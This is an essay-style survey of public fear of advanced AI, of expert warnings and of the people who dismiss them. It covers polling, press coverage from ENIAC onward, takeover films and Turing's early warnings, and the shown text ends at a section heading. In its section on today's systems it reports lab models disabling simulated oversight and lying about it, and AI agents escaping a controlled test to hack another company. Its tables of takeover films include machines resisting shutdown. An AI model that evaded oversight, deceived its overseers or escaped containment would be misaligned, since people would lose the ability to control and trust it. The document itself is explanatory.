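# Public fear of advanced AI, expert warnings, and those who dismiss them

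## What is feared, who counts as an expert, and what dismissal means

Public fear of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the worry that machines able to do much of what human minds do will cause large-scale harm by taking people's work, arming criminals or escaping human control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of machines escaping control to the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, and newspapers have carried versions of it since reporters first saw an electronic computer in 1946. By September 2026, after a summer of incidents and a public resignation at a leading AI company, about three in four Americans told pollsters that they were concerned about AI and human survival. Other people, including some who helped invent the technology, find the idea that AI threatens human survival absurd.

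Hardly anyone who has to take a view on the risks of advanced AI can check the technical claims. Forming a view is harder still because those who warn of the risks and those who dismiss the warnings are often arguing about different things.

### Four fears

Losing work to machines is the fear closest to ordinary experience. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could perform or assist with tasks in about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies. This is a measure of exposure, not a forecast of unemployment. When Bengio and colleagues wrote, studies in Denmark and the United States had found no effect on total employment, though several others had found fewer young people in work in the most exposed occupations.

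A different fear is misuse, in which the machine works as its user intends and helps them defraud a pensioner, break into a hospital's computers or grow a pathogen.

Machine takeover is an outcome in which machines come to decide what happens instead of people, whether or not people survive. It does not require robots or a revolt. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the people overseeing them, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control themselves.

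Extinction is the death of every human being, and it can come apart from takeover in both directions. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, once published his own guesses item by item. In Christiano (2023), *what's the probability of a really bad outcome from AI?*, he put AI takeover at 22 per cent and the death of most humans because of a takeover at 11 per cent. He gave another 9 per cent to most humans dying for other reasons around the time that people build powerful AI, such as a more destructive war, and 15 per cent to humanity ruining its future in some further way. Takeover, the other deaths and the other kinds of ruin add up to 46 per cent. So a journalist looking for Christiano's "chance of doom" could print 11 or 46 and be quoting him accurately either time. (Even the lower figure is for most people dying, which is not quite extinction.)

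The usual umbrella term is existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's original definition, in *Existential Risk* (2013), is somewhat wider and includes any permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for a desirable future, whatever the cause. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why extinction alone is not an adequate definition. Humanity will eventually die out, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy, so the catastrophe must be dying out early.

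Public argument seldom separates these fears. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who thinks the fears are overblown, complained in October 2026 about the publicity companies get from claims that "AI could end the world or lead to job loss", according to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026). The two outcomes would have different causes, and evidence against one is hardly evidence against the other.

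### Today's systems, and why people discuss loss of control

The AI systems in the news are mostly general-purpose models, which can write text, produce images and code, or operate a computer, whereas an older program might only play chess. Developers build a network of simple connected units, feed it enormous quantities of text or images, and let an automatic procedure strengthen or weaken the connections when the network makes mistakes, instead of writing out its rules themselves. The resulting model can do many things that nobody specified, and its developers cannot fully predict how it will behave. An AI agent is such a model with tools and some freedom to use them, so it can run code, send messages and work through a long task with little human supervision.

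The worry about control starts from that unpredictability. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It could still find its way around, but training had given it the wrong goal. This is harmless in a game, but the people who worry are thinking of systems capable enough to keep pursuing a wrong goal while others try to stop them. Similar behavior has appeared on a small scale in the laboratory, where models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done.

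Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining it extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would need the capabilities to undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and deployment somewhere that gives them enough access and permissions for it to matter. A sceptic can doubt any of these conditions. Some experts think AI will never have the capabilities, while others think monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Still others think outcomes as extreme as extinction are plausible.

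In February 2026 the same report judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. That judgement now needs a caveat because of an incident that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, revealed the following summer. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (The Straits Times, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, at first without either company knowing. People regained control, so this was not loss of control in the report's sense, but it went well beyond a staged demonstration. NDTV Profit reports that Ng called the episode a set of engineering problems to solve, which is fair but leaves open how hard those problems are. Researchers outside the companies now treat loss of control as an ordinary research topic, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus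 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a separate heading for assessing the risk.

### Who counts as an expert

An AI researcher is someone who publishes or works on AI methods, whatever they know about its risks. An AI safety specialist is a researcher who studies how advanced AI could cause harm and how to prevent it. The two kinds of knowledge go together only loosely. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or jobs in machine learning. 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or knew little more than the name. This is the basic AI safety idea that systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The safety specialists were less familiar with some of the standard tools of machine learning.

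The groups also differed in their opinions. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI scored 1.57 among safety specialists, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among people in industry. These scores are uncertain because only about one in ten of those invited responded, and there were only about ten safety specialists, most of them from a single fellowship programme. Field suggests that unfamiliarity with the safety literature may explain much of the scepticism. But worry might equally lead people to read the literature, and a single survey cannot separate the two effects.

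Company leaders are another kind of expert. They see test results that outsiders do not, and they have money at stake, though it doesn't push them all the same way. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has called for a slowdown. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that much of AI runs on, has accused Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, of frightening the public without scientific evidence. Hinton replied by pointing to Nvidia's commercial interest in rapid development, as Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) reports.

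Forecasters are a fourth group. Superforecasters are people whom researchers have identified for their record of accurate probability forecasts on many subjects. They may know a lot about how often dramatic predictions fail but very little about neural networks.

Everyone else is a lay person, meaning someone with no professional knowledge of AI, however expert in other fields. A virologist, for example, can be a lay person about AI but an authority on the pandemic it might help someone start. People's field of work also seems to shape which dangers they notice. WIRED magazine asked a panel about AI's real dangers. According to Mediafax's Romanian summary, *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* (2026), a biologist spoke of pathogens, a computer scientist of cyberattacks, and an economic campaigner of jobs.

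Lay people can hardly avoid deferring to some of these groups, which means adopting their judgement because of who they are, without assessing the argument. Deference goes wrong most easily when speakers go beyond what they know. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made this point about Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that humanity might not survive the next few years. Marcus (2026), *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that Coxon can testify to what people inside the companies think, but argues that some of his other claims fall outside his expertise and complains that the media rarely distinguish between the two.

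All these groups include sceptics. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says he has "zero concerns" about extinction in Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Heidy Khlaaf, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, told the WIRED panel that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence; she is alarmed instead by the prospect of unreliable models in nuclear operations. Philip Ball, a science writer outside the field, argues in Ball (2026), *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, that the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. A quarter of American adults say they are not so concerned, or not concerned at all.

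### Three forms of dismissal

Dismissal means setting a warning aside by denying that the harm is likely, that it is urgent, or that the person warning is sincere. The word carries no verdict, since some warnings deserve to be set aside. Three invented remarks show the difference:

- Unlikely: "A program that finishes your sentences is not going to take over the world."
- Not urgent: "Ask me again in fifty years; right now I'd like it to stop inventing court cases."
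- Not sincere: "Of course he says it could kill us all, he's raising money."

LeCun's "zero concerns" is similar to the first remark. The second closely resembles a statement in Field's questionnaire, where 42 per cent of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence was "too far away to be worth worrying about". Field defined the term as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Ng made the third kind of remark when, according to NDTV Profit, he said companies had three motives for stoking fear: publicity, persuading investors that the technology must be powerful, and persuading regulators to block free competitors. In the same speech he also made the first kind, saying that technology "just doesn't work that way".

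Each form of dismissal in such a speech needs different evidence. Whether takeover is likely depends on facts about machines and the people who run them. Whether it is urgent depends on timing and on what else the same money and attention could do. Whether a warner is sincere cannot settle either question, because a company may exaggerate a real danger for profit. The charge of insincerity is somewhat plausible against a chief executive looking for investors, but much less so against an employee who resigns.

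Someone can also dismiss one fear without dismissing the rest. Marcus rejects outright the idea of extinction by 2030, but he insists in the same piece that AI is already doing harm, and he thinks talk of doomsday distracts from it. Much of this quarrel is about framing, the choice of words, images and emphasis that presents an issue as one kind of problem rather than another. Ng frames AI as a problem of patient repair when he compares it to aviation, which engineers made safe by fixing one fault after another. The comparison is apt if people can survive the accidents along the way and learn from them, which those who fear extinction doubt.

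### What a survey can measure

Surveys supply much of the evidence about who fears AI. They can measure at least five things: how people feel about AI, how likely they think harm is, how they rank AI against other worries, which policies they prefer, and how they behave. Headlines tend to report all five as "concern".

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 52 per cent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent worried more about autonomous agents doing so. 86 per cent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. At least 13 per cent therefore wanted the standards without reporting concern about survival, so support for regulation is a poor measure of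 fear of extinction.

The mismatch can also run the other way. In a poll for Politico, the research firm Public First asked Americans how likely AI was to destroy humanity. According to *Poll* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet TheBlaze, 17 per cent thought it almost certain, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, a total of 63 per cent. Only 48 per cent wanted to pause development, so at least 15 per cent of respondents saw a moderate or greater risk but did not choose a pause.

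A question of that kind is meant to measure estimated probability in words, but one person's "moderate" may be another's one in twenty. Numbers are clearer but no more scientific. When Hinton speaks of a 10 per cent risk or more, he is giving a judgement about an uncertain future, as Geo News points out, and no test has produced the figure.

Answers to policy questions depend heavily on the options offered. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30 per cent chose to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, while 47 per cent chose to slow down. In the Politico poll two weeks earlier, 48 per cent wanted a pause. The questions differed in other ways too, but the middle option of slowing down probably accounts for some of the gap.

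Researchers measure salience by how readily an issue comes to mind unprompted and how high people rank it against other issues, such as rent or health care. Having people rank two dangers from AI against each other doesn't measure this. Behaviour, such as how people vote, what they give money to and whether they change career, is harder still to measure, and surveys mostly rely on what respondents say about themselves. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times, 69 per cent of respondents said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown, but nobody checked whether they had.

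### Documents, polls, experiments and forecasts

Surveys are only one kind of evidence, and each kind has limits. Documents such as newspapers, films and scientific papers show what people could read and see at the time, and content analysis (the systematic coding and counting of themes or tone in a body of texts) can show how often, but neither can show what the audience believed. Polls show how many people pick a given answer to a given wording, but not why they pick it or how firmly they hold it. In a survey experiment, respondents randomly receive different texts or questions so that researchers can measure the effect of the difference. This can show that a text changed people's answers, but only a later follow-up can show whether the change lasted. Forecasts show what people expect, and those about the near future can eventually be checked against events. A forecast of extinction is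 harder to check, because nobody would be left to confirm it if it came true, and ten safe years would not prove that a forecaster who said 10 per cent was wrong.

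## Newspapers, advertisements and films from 1946 to the present

In February 1946 the United States War Department invited reporters to the Moore School of Engineering in Philadelphia to see ENIAC, a machine that engineers had built in secret during the war. It weighed 30 tons and contained more than 17,000 vacuum tubes. It was probably the first electronic computer that most newspaper readers heard of, though earlier computers existed. Reporters had very little time to find words for it, and many called it a "brain".

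### ENIAC and the "electronic brain"

The army had wanted ENIAC to calculate the paths of artillery shells. At the demonstration, the mathematician Arthur Burks told the reporters that the machine would add 5,000 numbers together. He pushed a button, and it finished before they looked up. It then calculated the path of a shell in 20 seconds, when the shell would have taken 30 seconds to reach its target. A person with a desk calculator took about three days to solve the same problem. Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, suggests a practical reason for the showmanship. Several leading engineers thought the machine was a waste of government money, and the Moore School needed more government money for a successor it was already developing.

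C. Dianne Martin, a computer scientist, collected 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles from 1946 and 1947. She worked mostly from the headlines, reasoning that a casual reader may take in little else. She used the nouns to identify what writers compared ENIAC to, the adjectives to identify the qualities they gave it, and the verbs to identify what they supposed it was doing. The recurring nouns were brain, robot, human, calculator and computer. Writers described the machine as fast, intelligent, infallible and conscious. The *Philadelphia Evening Bulletin* said it thought "Faster than Einstein", and the *Boston Post* captioned a picture "No problem too tough for Robot". The pictures probably added to this impression. Although there was a group photograph of the eight men responsible for ENIAC, the newspapers preferred to show a huge room full of wires and switches, with small figures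 walking about inside it.

It is hard to know how typical this coverage was. Martin found the articles in the records of a later lawsuit between computer companies, among the papers of two computer pioneers, and she assumes that they represent what the press was printing. She does not report how many headlines used each word. The headlines she reprints are also much more boastful than frightening. The thinking machine was first presented to the public as a marvel, and readers mostly had to infer any threat themselves. A writer for the *Los Alamos Times* did call ENIAC "a mathematical Frankenstein", but went on to praise it for not making the mistakes that a person would.

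The people who built computers tried to correct this impression. The War Department cautioned that ENIAC would not replace original human thought, and the *New York Journal-American* printed the caution, but under a headline about the army's "Robot Brain". The best-known protest came from Douglas Hartree, a British physicist and mathematician who had tested ENIAC. In October 1946 he described it in *Nature* as "An Electronic Calculating Machine". *The Times* of London covered the subject on 1 November under the headline "An Electronic Brain". Hartree wrote to object, and the next week the paper published his letter under a heading that called the term misleading and the machine "No Substitute for Thought".

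The protest had no visible effect. On 6 November, at about the time the letter appeared, Britain's Department of Scientific and Industrial Research announced in a press release that the National Physical Laboratory had designed "a New Automatic Brain". The press release doesn't quite fit Martin's account, which is mainly one of sober scientists and an excitable press, because the exaggeration came from a scientific institution.

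### Television, cartoons and the fear for jobs

Television had the same difficulty in explaining computers to people who would never touch one. On 16 December 1951 the broadcaster Edward Murrow introduced Whirlwind, a computer built for the US Navy, on the CBS programme *See It Now*, admitting to "considerable trepidation". Its screen displayed a greeting with his name, and it solved a problem about a rocket for an admiral. Murrow then said he had understood neither the question nor the answer. He also asked whether the computer had "a human element".

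A year later CBS hired a UNIVAC, one of the first commercial computers, for election night. Advertisements promised that "a robot computer" would give the fastest reporting in history. Sig Mickelson, who ran the network's news, later explained that the novelty was good for publicity but that viewers might not be ready for too much technology, so CBS decided to humanise the machine and treat it half as a joke. The presenter chatted to it and called it impolite when it didn't reply, although he was talking to a teletype and the computer was in Philadelphia. At half past eight, with about 5 per cent of the vote in, UNIVAC predicted a landslide for Eisenhower. Pollsters had not expected one, and the engineers were so sure the forecast was a mistake that they held it back for two hours. It was within four electoral votes of the result.

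Broadcasters described the computer as a colleague to make it less alarming, but this made it easier to imagine as a rival. The computer was also hard to classify, which is part of what makes a monster in fiction. Frankenstein's creature is neither quite a man nor quite a thing, and the same was largely true of a cabinet of valves that had been given a name and a temper. The title of Atkinson's (2017) *'The Robots are Coming!'* comes from a 1953 magazine article whose author pictured a horde of "mechanical men" invading civilisation. Atkinson also quotes a 1949 book in which Edmund Berkeley, an enthusiast for the new machines, wondered how people would control "these robots, these Frankensteins", and then asked what would be left for people to do to earn a living.

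Comedies and cartoons took up the fear that computers would replace workers. In William Marchant's play *The Desk Set*, which opened on Broadway in 1955, an engineer arrives to install an "electronic brain" in a broadcasting company's research department, and the women who work there conclude that it will replace them. In the 1957 film version, the computer fires the whole department, the head of the network and the engineer, who isn't on the payroll. In a cartoon of the period, a tearful executive explains that he is attached to one particular button because it does the job he did when he first joined the firm.

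Computer companies took the anxiety seriously. According to Mangrum (2025), in *What if computer history were a romantic comedy?*, IBM's president, Thomas Watson Sr., wanted one of the firm's first machines to be called a calculator. He feared that the word "computer", which had always meant a person who did sums for a living, would make people think of unemployment. The industry later ran a full public relations campaign against the idea that electronic brains would destroy jobs, and its representatives testified before Congress. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* describes these efforts, drawing on the work of Charles Yood, then a doctoral student in history, who had found boxes of such cartoons and press releases in IBM's archives.

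Early evidence seemed to support the industry. In 1961 the Bureau of Labor Statistics studied 20 companies that had installed a large computer and found that they had laid off only nine of the 2,800 employees affected. Yood warns against relying on that figure. Some companies instead moved workers to other departments and relied on women leaving when they married or became pregnant, so jobs could disappear without layoffs. Yood also argues that the "giant brain" image was perhaps the biggest reason computers were slow to reach their potential in offices. This is less convincing, because he gives other good reasons himself. The early machines could do little beyond tasks such as payroll, and senior managers did not want to hand their data over to young specialists.

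### Automation and the scientific magazines

By the 1960s computers had spread well beyond the payroll office. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) reports that American manufacturers had seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and about 7,500 ten years later. Optimists expected automation to raise productivity and free people from drudgery, while pessimists expected it to cause unemployment and make those who kept their jobs work at the machine's pace.

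Some of the pessimists worried about more than jobs. The critic Lewis Mumford argued in 1964 that large technical systems had always had one weakness, their dependence on human beings who might disobey, and that automation was removing it. He thought such systems could escape the control even of the managers and engineers who ran them. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith wrote that people were becoming the servants of the machine they had created to serve them. Both accounts describe something close to what Bengio and colleagues now call passive loss of control, and neither requires anyone to build a malevolent robot.

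Some treatments for the general public were lighter. In Felicia Lamport's comic poem "A Sigh for Cybernetics", published in 1961, thinking machines outwit their masters and threaten to make mincemeat of "Wieners". The pun relied on readers knowing of Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who had founded cybernetics and was by then seriously warning about learning machines. In 1960, CBS had broadcast *The Thinking Machine*, a programme in which actors performed a short Western written by a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Atkinson reprints the programme's publicity. Douglas Ross, who led the project, assured authors they were in no danger, since the chances of "a transistorized Tolstoy" were "infinitely negligible".

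In *Imagining the thinking machine*, the media scholars Simone Natale and Andrea Ballatore argue against Martin that scientists did more than issue corrections during this period. They examined *Scientific American* and *New Scientist* from the 1950s to 1975 because researchers wrote for both magazines and an educated public read them. From roughly 1,240 articles in the first and 600 in the second, they closely read about 100 of the most relevant in each and found three recurring habits.

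One habit was to borrow words from living things. The neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter suggested in 1950 that computer designers had unknowingly copied their own brains. In 1971 *New Scientist* ran an article about a robot's sense of touch under the title "Japanese Robot Has Real Feeling". The next habit was to move unsolved problems into the near future. A contributor in 1964 had no doubt that within twenty years a single computer would control the traffic in the busier parts of cities. The last was to air controversy, and both magazines printed sceptics alongside the promises. One sceptic, the physicist Louis Ridenour, calculated in 1951 that an electronic brain as complex as a human one would need a skyscraper to house it and the power of Niagara to run it.

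Natale and Ballatore go further and argue that sceptics helped to keep the idea of the thinking machine alive. They compare artificial intelligence with parapsychology, where believers and debunkers need each other to attract an audience. This is an appealing interpretation, but their evidence cannot confirm it. The two hundred articles they chose for relevance can show that promises and objections appeared side by side, but not that the idea would have faded without the critics. The criticism of Martin is better supported, since even a few scientists writing about machines with brains and feelings are enough to show that journalists did not invent the comparison alone.

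### The takeover plot

Headline writers in 1946 freely used the word "robot", which came from Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, a play about human extinction. The play dates from 1920, a quarter of a century before ENIAC, and already contains most elements of the story that later films told.

| Work | What people build | What goes wrong | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* (1920) | Artificial workers of living tissue, which governments also use as soldiers | The robots revolt against their makers | The robots kill every human being except one |
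| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | HAL 9000, a computer that runs a spaceship | HAL appears to make an error, and two astronauts discuss disconnecting it | HAL kills the crew apart from one man, who shuts it down |
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | A computer with sole control of American nuclear missiles | It links up with its Soviet counterpart and launches missiles when people cut the connection | Colossus rules the world, and humanity survives |
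| *The Terminator* (1984) | A computer network that runs American defences | The network decides that all people are a threat and starts a nuclear war | The survivors fight the machines |

In all four, people build a machine for a purpose that seems sensible to them and give it powers they cannot easily take back. Two of the plots involve disconnecting the machine. HAL acts against the astronauts when it learns that they may switch it off, and the designers of Colossus can't reach it because they have sealed it away from enemies. Military control also recurs in the plots, and it had a basis in fact, since governments in those decades were connecting computers to air defences.

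The bodies and motives of fictional machines changed a great deal. Čapek's robots are manufactured people, and their revolt looks much like a workers' revolt. HAL and Colossus have practically no bodies, and they seem to be doing their jobs. HAL insists that it is protecting the mission, and Colossus, built to prevent war, does so by taking control of everyone. Skynet, the computer network in *The Terminator*, regards people as enemies and sends metal soldiers after them. In *Ex Machina* (2015), the machine is an android that escapes from a locked house largely by manipulating a young man who feels sorry for it.

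*R.U.R.* ends in human extinction, whereas *Colossus* ends in machine takeover without extinction. The difference matters for interpreting polls and headlines, because a person who says that AI fears come "from the movies" might have either outcome in mind. *Colossus* also fairly illustrates a worry that safety researchers have today, that a system will pursue the goal it was given by means nobody wanted. Journalists and even researchers nonetheless tend to cite *The Terminator*, which illustrates this worry poorly because its network seems to be hostile from the start.

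Takeover stories are easy to find because people look for them, but the same decades also produced plenty of harmless fictional machines. In a Bugs Bunny cartoon, Wile E. Coyote buys a do-it-yourself UNIVAC and follows its advice from one disaster to the next, until Bugs turns out to have been inside the machine writing the answers. The family in *The Jetsons* has a robot housemaid. A handful of famous films can show that a plot was available to audiences, and when, but not how much of what they watched used it.

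### Counting the news, 1986 to 2016

News coverage is easier to count, because newspapers leave a nearly complete archive. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) used every article that *The New York Times* published between January 1986 and the middle of 2016, more than three million. A search for "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "robot" found over 8,000 paragraphs. Three paid workers on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk then read each paragraph, scored it from pessimistic to optimistic about the future of AI, and marked any hopes and concerns from a prepared list that they saw in it.

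Coverage of AI fell after 1987, when investment and interest in the field collapsed, and reached its lowest point in 1995. It rose steeply from late 2009. Throughout the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one, but the concerns changed. In 1988 writers worried most about AI's lack of progress. By the 2010s they worried more about jobs and about loss of control, and the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control had more than tripled since the 1980s.

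Although the figure more than tripled, it started low. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of loss of control in three decades. They counted a concern as present if any one of the three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, about one in five of the paragraphs counted under it were false alarms. Requiring two workers to mark the concern removed the false alarms but missed about 40 per cent of the genuine cases, so the lenient rule was a reasonable choice for something so rare.

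A more awkward problem is the definition that the study used. It described loss of control as people losing control of powerful AI systems, "e.g., Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios". The examples may have led workers to pass over a dull paragraph about inadequate oversight and to mark a joke about killer robots. Since the study covered the whole newspaper, a film review might also count for as much as a report from a laboratory. On the other hand, some of the rise plainly came from journalists reporting what scientists were saying. One of the paper's examples is a news story from 2009 about computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. (Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, had himself chaired a study of AI's long-term future with a colleague at about that time.)

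AI researchers have complained for years that the press is prejudiced against their field, but these figures are evidence against that, at least for *The New York Times* before 2016. *Dream machine* (2026) repeats the complaint. It says that the media have largely manufactured the panic about AI, because advertising rewards sensation, and that they skip over practical problems to write about killer robots. It cites Zachary Lipton, a professor of machine learning, who called the coverage "sensationalised crap", but it gives no count of articles to support the accusation.

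Garvey and Maskal tested the complaint directly in 2020 with sentiment analysis, in which software scores how positive or negative the language of a text is. Their results did not support the claim that the news media were biased against AI. This method can mislead because, as Fast and Horvitz had already pointed out, the tone of the words isn't the same as optimism about the future. An article can predict catastrophe in calm language, or tell a patient's sad story before describing a machine that helps. Still, two studies with quite different methods did not find the hostility that the researchers complained of.

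Lipton could reply that bias was never the point, and that a favourable article can still be rubbish. Neither study checked whether articles were accurate. Martin's headlines about ENIAC, for example, were very favourable but quite wrong about what the machine could do.

### Coverage since ChatGPT

Most counts of AI news stop before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. That release brought more articles than paid readers could reasonably classify, and researchers have begun to use language models instead. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) has perhaps the most useful figure for existential risk. The researchers gathered English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and were able to download 42,853 of them. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the 16,312 articles that reported a negative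 impact of AI, summarise each impact, and sort the summaries into categories the researchers had worked out by hand on a sample of 1,060.

Of the 16,312 articles, 50.6 per cent reported risks to society, such as lost jobs and political deception. Legal risks and threats to people's rights, including privacy violations and discrimination, appeared in 32.9 per cent. Existential risks appeared in 7.24 per cent, compared with 8.29 per cent for unsafe content, such as sexual deepfakes, and 1.86 per cent for environmental damage. An article could fall into several categories.

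The 7.24 per cent is a share of the articles that reported harm. It comes to about 1,180 articles, less than 3 per cent of all the AI articles in the collection. The category included human extinction, wars that might follow from losing control of AI, and systems acting against human interests, so extinction alone must have had a smaller share. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the belief that the news covers little except doomsday, but they are consistent with the milder complaint that doomsday gets more space than, say, AI's use of electricity and water.

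GPT-4o's labels were not very reliable. On the sample that people had also coded, it scored 0.60 for accuracy across all categories, where 1 is perfect, and about 15 per cent of its labels were plainly irrelevant. Allaham and colleagues kept only the six categories in which it found at least 70 per cent of the cases that the human coders had found, including existential risk. Errors on this scale probably do not account for the difference between 50 and 7 per cent, but they may account for the much smaller differences between regions. Existential risk appeared in 9 per cent of harm articles in Europe and the Middle East and was rarest in Africa. Right-leaning outlets reported it somewhat more than left-leaning ones (9.1 against 6.8 per cent).

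*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, a second study by the same team (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covered 31,252 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa over the same period. It sorted the harms differently, using a list that researchers had compiled from 56 earlier classifications. Social, economic and environmental risks, which form a single category on that list, again dominated. In the United States, left-leaning outlets gave these risks the most attention, while right-leaning outlets reported most on criminals and other hostile users, and neither group focused mainly on AI takeover.

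A newer approach is to identify the moral of a news story. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) examines why someone told each story, which captures its point of view better than a list of topics can. The study finds that North American news leans unusually strongly towards cautionary tales about AI, and that this leaning is closely associated with North American news being more negative in general than news from other regions. If American journalists tell gloomy stories about most things, their gloomy stories about AI are poor evidence of a particular bias against it, although readers see those stories whatever the reason.

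The tone may also have changed since the period that Fast and Horvitz studied. *The Many Morals of AI* cites earlier work that found AI coverage becoming more negative in recent years. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) finds that the share of articles about AI-related risks in *The Wall Street Journal* was low before 2016, and that such articles have been a persistent part of the coverage since. That study covers risks that matter to investors, including regulation and competition between firms as well as dangers that might frighten the public, so more articles about "AI risk" do not necessarily mean more articles about AI takeover.

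Existential risk had nonetheless become a recognisable kind of story by then. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes an earlier study that divided AI news into four narratives: existential risk, immediate risks to society, a balance of risks, and "effective accelerationism", the view that people should develop AI as fast as they can. Journalists can therefore now write about existential risk without first explaining what kind of story it is, although such stories are not necessarily common.

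None of these samples represents everything in print. Allaham and colleagues used only English-language articles in both studies, and paywalls and dead links kept them from reading 74 per cent of the selected articles in the larger study and over 80 per cent in the smaller one. Newspapers that charge readers may well cover AI differently from those that don't. The articles also stop in October 2024, before the incidents and the public resignation of 2026, so the share for existential risk could be much higher now.

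### What the counts leave out

Newspaper articles don't directly show what the public believed. Martin argues that the press shaped how people saw computers for decades, and her evidence is that people surveyed from 1963 onwards still agreed with claims like those in the 1946 headlines. The press may have given them those ideas, but they could also have picked them up from films, cartoons or engineers who came to time their work. Editors also choose headlines they expect readers to like, so a match between headlines and survey answers may show the readers' influence on the newspaper.

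Fast and Horvitz treat *The New York Times* as a stand-in for public opinion, and they tried to check this. They trained a program on their marked paragraphs to recognise talk of losing control of AI, then ran it on posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence on the discussion site Reddit. The trend on Reddit resembled the trend in the newspaper, which is some evidence that the concern was not confined to journalists. But people who discuss artificial intelligence on Reddit are not a representative sample of the public, and they and the journalists may have been reacting to the same news.

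Counting also gives every article the same weight. A short item that nobody read adds as much to the 7.24 per cent as a front-page interview with a Nobel laureate who fears for humanity. One vivid story may stay with a reader longer than fifty about privacy, but people who regularly read vivid stories may get used to them, or may have stopped believing them years ago.

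## Scientists' warnings since 1951 and how other scientists answered them

Some pioneers of computing raised the idea of machines taking over, so journalists did not invent it. Others who knew the machines equally well told them they were wrong.

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s, began with the reasons people gave for believing that machines could never think. Turing (1950) calls one of them the "Heads in the Sand" objection, which holds that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope such machines are impossible. People seldom said this openly, he wrote, but it affected most of those who thought about the subject. He expected it to be strongest among intellectuals, who value thinking above other abilities and like to base human superiority on it. He offered them consolation instead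 of a refutation. Dread is not evidence either way, but Turing was guessing at his opponents' motives, and people can have better reasons to doubt that machines could think.

Ada Lovelace had raised an objection in 1842, when she wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She said it could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing agreed with Douglas Hartree, the physicist who had complained to *The Times* about "electronic brains", that her remark fitted the machines of her time but left open whether someone could build equipment that learned. Turing then considered a variant of her objection, that a machine can never surprise anyone. He replied that machines often surprised him, because knowing the facts that go into a calculation is not the same as knowing everything that follows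 from them.

Turing began his 1951 BBC radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, by admitting that most scientists probably regarded "mechanical brains" as a newspaper stunt. He then warned that if a machine could think, it might think better than people do, and that even if people kept it in its place by turning off the power at strategic moments, the species would feel "greatly humbled" (quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Wilks, 2019). He went further in another talk that year, saying that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", so people should expect them to take control at some stage.

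It is unclear how seriously he meant this. He thought the danger would come within the next millennium, if it came at all, and he illustrated it with Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. *Mocking AI Panic* points out that the novel is a satire. He also said little about how machines that could think well would gain power.

### Wiener's argument from speed

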